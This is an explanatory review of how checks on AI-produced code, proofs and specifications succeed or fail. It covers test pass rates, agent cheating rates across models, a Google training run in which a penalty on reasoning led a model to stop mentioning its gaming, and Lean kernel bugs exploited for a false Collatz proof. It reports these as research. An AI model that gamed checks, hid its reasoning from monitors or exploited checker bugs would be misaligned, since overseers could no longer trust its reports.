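Suppose an agent's tests all pass after 95% of its good changes and 75% of its bad ones, and it has no other evidence of which changes are good. The pass rates differ by 0.2, so the agent's rates of rejecting good changes and accepting bad ones must add up to at least 0.8, and at least one of them must be 0.4 or more. If the agent accepts only the changes that pass, it rejects 5% of the good ones and accepts 75% of the bad ones. A different rule could lower one error rate by raising the other, but no rule could bring the total below 0.8.

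In training, a *J* of 0.2 might be good enough if the errors are roughly random. Errors matter more when a check is used to accept changes to a program, because each new version replaces the old one. If a rule wrongly accepts 40% of bad changes and the agent proposes five bad changes, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, assuming the errors are independent.

The bound is conditional, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to any evidence, including evidence from an outside check, and it doesn't show that an agent's own tests are usually uninformative. The agents in ReVeal wrote useful tests, though they had learned to do so from known correct solutions. The size of *d* for a particular agent has to be measured.

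### Tests that were there before the agent

Many agents work on software that already has tests. People wrote those tests without knowing about the agent, so the tests are independent of it, but they may miss many mistakes. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Small but Mighty* for an agent that rewrites its own harness, the code that sends prompts to the model, carries out its commands and records the results. A mistake in the harness affects everything the agent does afterwards, including its later rewrites.

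GPT-5.4 revised eight parts of the harness of a small open coding agent. Some revisions aimed to make the code faster or tidier while keeping its behaviour the same. Others looked similar but changed what the code did, for example by storing the result of a function whose correct answer changes over time. After two people checked the revisions, 217 were classed as changing the behaviour and 253 as keeping it the same.

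The project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions and none of the harmless ones. They caught 72% of behaviour-changing revisions to the part that runs commands, but 2.6% of those to the part that calls the language model.

Cheng and colleagues then used a language model to search for better tests. Their method scores a set of tests by how much of the code it runs and how many mutants (copies of the code with a small deliberate fault) it catches. It looks for good sets at several sizes and picks the smallest of the best ones, because a short set runs quickly and a model can read all its failures. The chosen tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the code's behaviour and 4.0% of the harmless ones. A decision took 3.5 seconds on average, less than with the project's own tests.

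In terms of the bound, pass or fail results from the project's own tests separated the two kinds of revision by a distance of about 0.25, while results from the new tests separated them by about 0.56. That is a large improvement, but 87 of the 217 behaviour-changing revisions still passed the new tests. Those revisions weren't attempts to get past these particular tests, and an agent that reads each failure and tries again might get more of them through.

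The new tests are also limited because they preserve whatever the code does now. If a sort function already drops repeated numbers, tests made from it may well require 3, 1, 3 to become 1, 3, and the repaired function would then fail them. They suit an agent tidying code that already works, but they can't show whether a deliberate change in behaviour is an improvement.

A language model wrote these tests, so a check doesn't have to come from a person to be useful. The model wrote them from the original code before anyone applied the revisions, and the revisions couldn't change them. The agents in the Atari study lacked that separation.

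### How often agents game checks

So far the agents have failed through honest mistakes, or something close to it. Agents also game checks, which means passing them without doing what the specification was meant to require. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

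| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are large enough that Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1.2% and 7.8%, so its place relative to nearby models means little. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The rates don't show how often these agents game tests in ordinary work, because they depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, and its definition covers overstepping the limits of a task as well as gaming a check. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

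A low rate of gaming can still matter in training. If seven honest attempts at a task fail and an eighth passes by gaming the check, the eighth is the only success in its group, so the method in *DeepSeekMath* strongly favours it and makes gaming more likely next time. This is most likely to happen on hard tasks, because honest successes are rare there.

Measuring how often agents game checks also requires a checker. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute had a language model read the full record of each run, including the agent's written reasoning, and label any cheating. The institute treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. The monitor will presumably miss more if agents stop writing about what they are doing.

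### Whether a check used in training still informs an overseer

Training a model against a check can improve the model while making the check less informative. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, and a checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An output that passes has about an 82% chance of being good. Now suppose the developer trains the model against this checker, and the share of good outputs rises to 70%. The checker still accepts 90% of the good outputs, but it now accepts 70% of the bad ones, because the model has also picked up habits that help bad outputs pass. An output that passes now has only a 75% chance of being good.

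In this invented example, more of the work is good after training, but the check is less informative. It used to raise an overseer's confidence from 50% to 82%, and now it raises it from 70% to 75%. Its *J* has fallen from 0.7 to 0.2. Whether anything like this happens depends on what the model learns.

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of gaming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for gaming accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

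Over the run, gaming-related words became 61% less frequent. The gaming itself didn't decrease, and solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of gaming cases that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so an overseer relying on those mentions would have missed more than a third of the cases by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

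This is an analogy from reasoning, not a test of proofs or citations, and it fits some of the three kinds of checkable output better than others. A model can easily satisfy a penalty on its words by not mentioning something it still does. But however long it trains against Lean's kernel, which checks formal proofs, it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug. A pass therefore means as much after training as it did before, as long as the theorem's statement is right.

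Citations are probably much closer to the Google case. The judge is usually a language model, and an agent trained against a particular judge might learn to choose passages and phrasings that judge accepts, whether or not they support the claim. Unit tests fall somewhere in between, because a test run always reports correctly whether the program gave the expected results, but training can favour programs that work only on the tested inputs. Nobody seems to have measured how much a human overseer can learn from a pass by a citation judge or a test suite before and after a model trains on it, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

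### Keeping some checks out of training

If training against a check can make it less reliable, a developer could reserve some checks for deciding whether to trust the result. Suppose a project has 200 tests, and the developer lets the agent train on 150 and hides the other 50. If the final program passes 98% of the visible tests and 96% of the hidden ones, the agent has probably learned the task. If it passes 98% of the visible tests but only 70% of the hidden ones, something is wrong that the developer could not have detected from the visible tests alone.

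The Atari study offers some support for secrecy. In one version, the outside check stayed the same but the agent also saw its scores. No model did better when it could see its scores, and five of six did worse. Doubao fell from 35.1 points to 12.7, and GPT-5.5 from 15.2 to 8.3. Guo and colleagues think the score became a new target for the agent. Results varied so much between runs that the evidence for harm is weak, but nothing suggests that revealing the scores helped. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

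The drawback of reserving a check is that the agent can't learn from it, and for citations or research reports a developer may not have good checks to spare. The case for reserving checks is also much weaker for proofs, where hiding the kernel would achieve nothing and it makes more sense to reserve a second, independently written kernel.

Reserved checks also become less reliable with repeated use, even if no model trains on them. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests them all on the same 100 reserved tasks. The best score will typically be about 59%, through luck alone. A developer who picks that version and reports its score overstates its ability by about nine points. Guo and colleagues avoided this by keeping their final evaluation separate from the games that the outside check used.

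Reliable checking therefore requires a steady supply of new reserved checks. Another model could write some of them, as one did for the harness tests, provided that the agent can't see or edit them and the developer doesn't later add them to the training data.

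## Whether people still control the specification and can trust the checker

A proof accepted by a proof assistant is reliable only if the formal statement is right and the assistant's kernel has no bugs, however long the model trained against the assistant. In 2026 people found both incorrect formal statements and kernel bugs, often with help from AI models.

### Statements that are wrong or too long to read

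On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In ordinary notation, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, it is:

$$n \ge 3 \ \Longrightarrow\ a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it without an error, because a false statement can be well formed. The statement that Anthropic's model proved avoids the problem by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero.

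A mistake like this does fairly little harm, since a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement and somebody will eventually ask why the proof is missing. A statement that is true but weaker than its author intended is more dangerous. The sorting specification that requires only order is an example, because a model can satisfy it without exposing the mistake.

Any mathematician who knows Lean could find the error in those two lines, but some statements are far longer. The attempt to state the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups and which the company Axiom recently announced it had formally proved. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the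 definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

Length matters because a single mistake can change what a theorem means. Suppose one line in 10,000 contains such a mistake, independently of the others. A two-line statement then has a 0.02% chance of being wrong. For 5,600 lines, the chance is:

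$$1 - 0.9999^{5600} \approx 0.43$$

If each line of a specification independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a 10,000-line specification would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one error. The error rate is invented, but even very careful authors would struggle to get thousands of lines right without some way of testing them.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the statement would be false and the proof would fail. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof doesn't rule out that error.

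### What the Lean code in OpenAI's release proved

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the 722 papers covered 372 open problems, and OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, they wrote that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Its notes warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

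A month later Buzzard wrote that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers but had never said that it stated their main theorems. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

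A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to one of those 38 papers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if no one had lied. The other 250 or so are not necessarily right, because code can state the main theorem and still get a detail wrong.

Some of the statements are easy to check. In one paper, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This was a major advance, though a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it six weeks later. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for anyone to rig it.

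### How people and models find misstated theorems

Experts who write statements by hand make mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes ten months of work on the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a leading mathematics journal. The team, which included Buzzard, wrote every statement in Lean by hand and reviewed each in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, partly by testing special cases and trying to disprove the statements.

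The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements after people who knew both Lean and the mathematics had approved them. In seven other cases they found a missing assumption in the published paper. One theorem puts an upper limit on a positive number, and the limit includes the factor log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the limit is zero and the theorem is false, so the paper should have required ℓ to be at least 2. Most of these omissions were trivial, and a specialist would probably have read past them, but a formal statement has to include every assumption.

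The team checked the models' findings by hand and fixed the errors before publishing. Nobody has found another mistake since, even though provers had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements by October. This is encouraging, but the team had chosen mostly theorems that were easy to state. They rated 74 of the journal's 207 recent papers at the two highest levels of difficulty and formalised none of those.

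Google DeepMind's collection of unsolved and solved problems in Lean has had similar trouble. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts 291 corrected statements by cause. In 83% of them, the original wording was clear and the person or model translating it into Lean had made a mistake. These ordinary translation errors are much easier to fix than the problem DeMillo and Lipton raised, that definitions of interesting concepts never settle. Concepts do sometimes need work, as when several attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems showed that the original question needed extra conditions.

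The project also uses provers to look for errors. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find that the statement was wrong, so an open problem solved in minutes is a reason to suspect the statement. This method works well for statements that are false or far too easy, but less well for one that is slightly weaker than the real conjecture and still very hard, because the prover can't settle either one.

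### How to test a specification that a model wrote

A program usually has no textbook theorem to compare its specification with, and its user may not read formal languages. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models can write the specification from a description in ordinary language. Its benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks based on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each task, the model writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs.

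A good specification has to accept everything the description allows and reject everything else. The researchers test this with four kinds of case. Their example is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, and returns −1 if the number isn't there:

| Test case | Correct verdict | A specification that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept | Requires each number to be larger than the one before |
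| Invalid input: 3, 2, 3 | Reject | Checks only the length of the list |
| Right answer: −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | Accept | Allows only positions in the list |
| Wrong answer: 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | Reject | Allows any position that holds a 20 |

Verus specifications are logical conditions that a computer can't normally run on an example. The researchers extended Verus to turn them into runnable code, so that each test gives a definite yes or no. Many of the test cases come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break one another's programs that had passed the official tests. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed.

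Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. Other leading models managed 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models 21.5% to 25.5%. Newer models would probably do better. But the scores are in a sense upper limits, because a specification can pass all the tests and still be wrong, and adding tests steadily lowered the measured success rate. Models often failed to write a correct specification for problems they could solve in code.

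Agarwal and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the specifications, which would be much easier than collecting tests. The model missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught.

Testing a specification only on outputs can miss a serious problem with its inputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification that accepted every correct output in its tests and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition ruled out all the inputs the program needed to handle. Any program satisfies such a specification, for the same reason that Lean accepts theorems about a prime equal to 4. The researchers built the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake. Agarwal and colleagues' tests on valid inputs would catch it.

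### Training models to write specifications

Once a computer can score a specification, a developer can train a model on the score. Wang, Yuan and colleagues did this for Lean in *AUXSPEC* (November 2026). Their system, AuXSpec, has the model write two versions of each postcondition, a logical description of a correct answer and a procedure that Lean can run.

For a program that tests whether a number *n* is prime, the logical version might require that no whole number except 1 and *n* divides *n*. That covers infinitely many numbers, so a computer can't check them one by one. The runnable version might try only the numbers from 2 to *n* − 1. A separate theorem establishes that the two versions always agree on valid inputs.

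Training works roughly like this:

1. The researchers collect a problem description and fix a set of test cases, including right answers, wrong answers and invalid inputs.
2. The model writes the precondition and both versions of the postcondition.
3. Lean compiles the file and runs the tests.
4. Language models judge, among other things, whether the specification matches the description and whether it merely restates a solution.
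5. The model earns the reward if its specification passes all of these checks.

Proving the agreement theorem would be slow, and training doesn't require it. When the researchers checked afterwards, the theorem held for 99.2% of the trained models' accepted specifications.

The researchers trained two open Qwen models on about 19,500 worked examples, then used the reward on 13,637 further tasks. They tested the models on 300 held-out problems, with four attempts at each. The share of problems with at least one passing attempt rose from 14.3% to 84.3% for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 0.7% to 82.7% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model beat every leading commercial model they tried. Because the smaller model started so low, much of its improvement may have come from learning to write Lean files that compile. But both models reached 90.5% on an older benchmark with different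 instructions, so they didn't just learn one file format.

The 300 test problems came from a set of 3,037 that other models had written up, all of which had passed the tests and the judges. Experts then read the 300 and still found errors in 21, or 7%. In nine of those, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so a proof that the two versions agree can't reveal the error.

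### What is left for people to decide

People contributed a good deal to AuXSpec even though they wrote none of the specifications it trained on. They wrote the problem descriptions, and the expected answers came from existing solutions. In Verus-SpecBench, contestants spent years inventing awkward inputs. The scoring system used these examples as its standard for what the problems meant. A company that wants a new payroll program has no such archive, so someone there has to say what the right answers are.

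A tool like TiCoder could ask users about a few examples on which candidate specifications disagree. Answering may take less work than writing a specification. If one version allows overtime pay on public holidays and another doesn't, a payroll manager can say which is right without reading any Lean.

Human review can be useful even if people aren't the best proofreaders. Models found 11 mistakes that Browning and colleagues had missed, while experts found 21 that AuXSpec's tests and judges had missed, so it makes sense to use both. But proofreading can't settle a choice that the description leaves open, as "remove duplicates" does, and the model will make that choice if the user doesn't.

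Some authors already leave most of the comparison between formal statements and the original text to AI. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) comes with a Lean package that lists 4,502 claims. The author's software confirmed that all of them use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate check confirmed that 3,653 theorems prove their statements as restated in another file. AI reviewed whether those statements match the book. The author discloses this, and comparing 4,502 claims by hand would take a lot of work. But a reader who relies on the package is trusting a model's reading of the mathematics as well as Lean's kernel.

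### The case for an independent specification

Zietsman argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular unless it has a specification from outside. A reviewer who sees only the code can't compare it with what the user wanted. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 9% of bugs. If they miss the same bugs, they will both miss 30%.

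Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap. Zietsman tried this in the experiment with bugs that broke specialist rules. The table shows how many of five reviews caught each bug.

| Rule the bug broke | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day starts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
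| Check digits in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The four models together caught four of the five bugs. Claude alone caught three, but Gemini alone also caught four, so in this case using all four models was no better than using Gemini.

Small hints also affected the results. Amazon Q had caught the gas-industry bug in all five reviews until Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at dates and times. In an earlier experiment, Claude reviewed a function that calculated interest rates by the wrong method. In all five reviews, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

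Each of these experiments used five functions, with bugs chosen to test the hypothesis. Zietsman calls the results directional, which seems fair. They support the claim that a reviewer needs information that isn't in the code, but they don't show that a person has to write the specification. AuXSpec suggests that a model can often write one if the test cases come from somewhere else.

A specification can also be independent because somebody wrote it before the work began. The collection *Formal Conjectures* has supplied several such specifications. In 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed both results. OpenAI also used the collection's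 statement of the Navier–Stokes problem for its Lean proof, changing only technical details such as notation.

AI tools now help write most new entries in the collection, but a person who knows the subject reviews each one, and an entry is usually there before anyone claims to have solved the problem. The review and the timing matter more than who wrote the entry. Reviewers can still miss mistakes, and one Erdős problem in the collection accidentally included an extra assumption. This would have made the proof less valuable if the proof had relied on it, but it didn't.

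### Bugs in proof checkers

DeMillo and Lipton's question about who checks the checker became much less theoretical on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar, an expert on proof checkers, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it relied on a bug in the kernel and contained no real argument against the conjecture.

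Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted by skybrian. The bug worked even against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources, according to the release notes of Lean (2026).

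The false proof had also passed a version of nanoda, the main independent checker, that was a week out of date. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had just fixed, and the proof used both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

A few days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). That bug did not affect comparator. In September they fixed two more problems in the kernel and one in the runtime, the software that runs every Lean program. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them using the company's internal models, according to the notes of Lean (2026). People working with Claude have also found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle, another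 proof assistant, has had kernel bugs too.

This doesn't mean that ordinary Lean proofs are likely to be wrong. The bugs fixed in September, for example, required deliberately constructed input, which a mathematician writing a proof in good faith would be very unlikely to produce. But the assumption of good faith doesn't apply to a model trained to get proofs accepted. If it happens on a bug that makes the kernel accept an invalid proof, it gets the same reward as for a valid one.

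According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post about a bet, everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof found the cheat, and so did Claude. One side of the bet expects a false proof to survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year. A false proof would be much easier to hide in 17 million lines than in a file people can read, which is one reason to worry about long proofs even when the formal statement is short.

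A correct kernel still doesn't guarantee that a verified program will run safely. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems says that for any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d)) = d$$

On its own, the theorem doesn't show that the program makes files smaller, because it would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. Claude ran the program over 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is remarkable for this kind of software. But it found one in Lean's runtime, as well as a way to crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified.

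### Using several checkers, and proving them correct

People usually guard against kernel bugs by running several checkers with different code. If three checkers each had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a million. Lean (2026) maintains a site where anyone can submit a kernel, partly because disagreements between kernels expose bugs that a single kernel would not reveal.

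The real chance may be higher because, as the Collatz case shows, someone who knows which checkers will be run on a proof can look for a bug in each. Checkers may also share code or design. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because part of lean4lean's code was translated from that kernel. One of the September bugs affected both Lean's kernel and nanoda, but probably not lean4lean.

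Still, each additional checker makes it harder to get a false proof accepted. Kumar's file relied on two separate bugs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared after all these fixes, and six kernels accepted its compact version. Anyone who attributed that result to a kernel bug would have to explain why all six accepted the same file.

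Developers can also prove that a checker is correct, as they did for con-leche and con-ron. Kumar's company uses another verified checker, Candle, which he helped write. Such a proof removes much of the doubt about whether the checker can be trusted, because it covers every input, including ones an attacker designs.

Proving a checker correct doesn't fully settle whether people can trust it. Another program has to check that proof, and the compiler and the hardware can still fail. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement of the checker's correctness expresses what was intended. But people need to read that statement only once and can then use the checker on any number of proofs, which is a much better use of an expert's time than reading 5,600 lines for a single theorem.

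Kernel bugs may be harder to repair in training than in ordinary use. A mathematician who hears about a bug can run old proofs through the corrected kernel and discard any that fail. A model trained with the faulty kernel has already learned from the proofs it wrongly accepted, so the developer may have to go back to an earlier version of the model and train it again. As a precaution, the developer can check every accepted proof with a different kernel before rewarding the model for it. Failed attempts don't need a second check, so if one attempt in ten succeeds, the second kernel runs only a tenth as many checks as the first.
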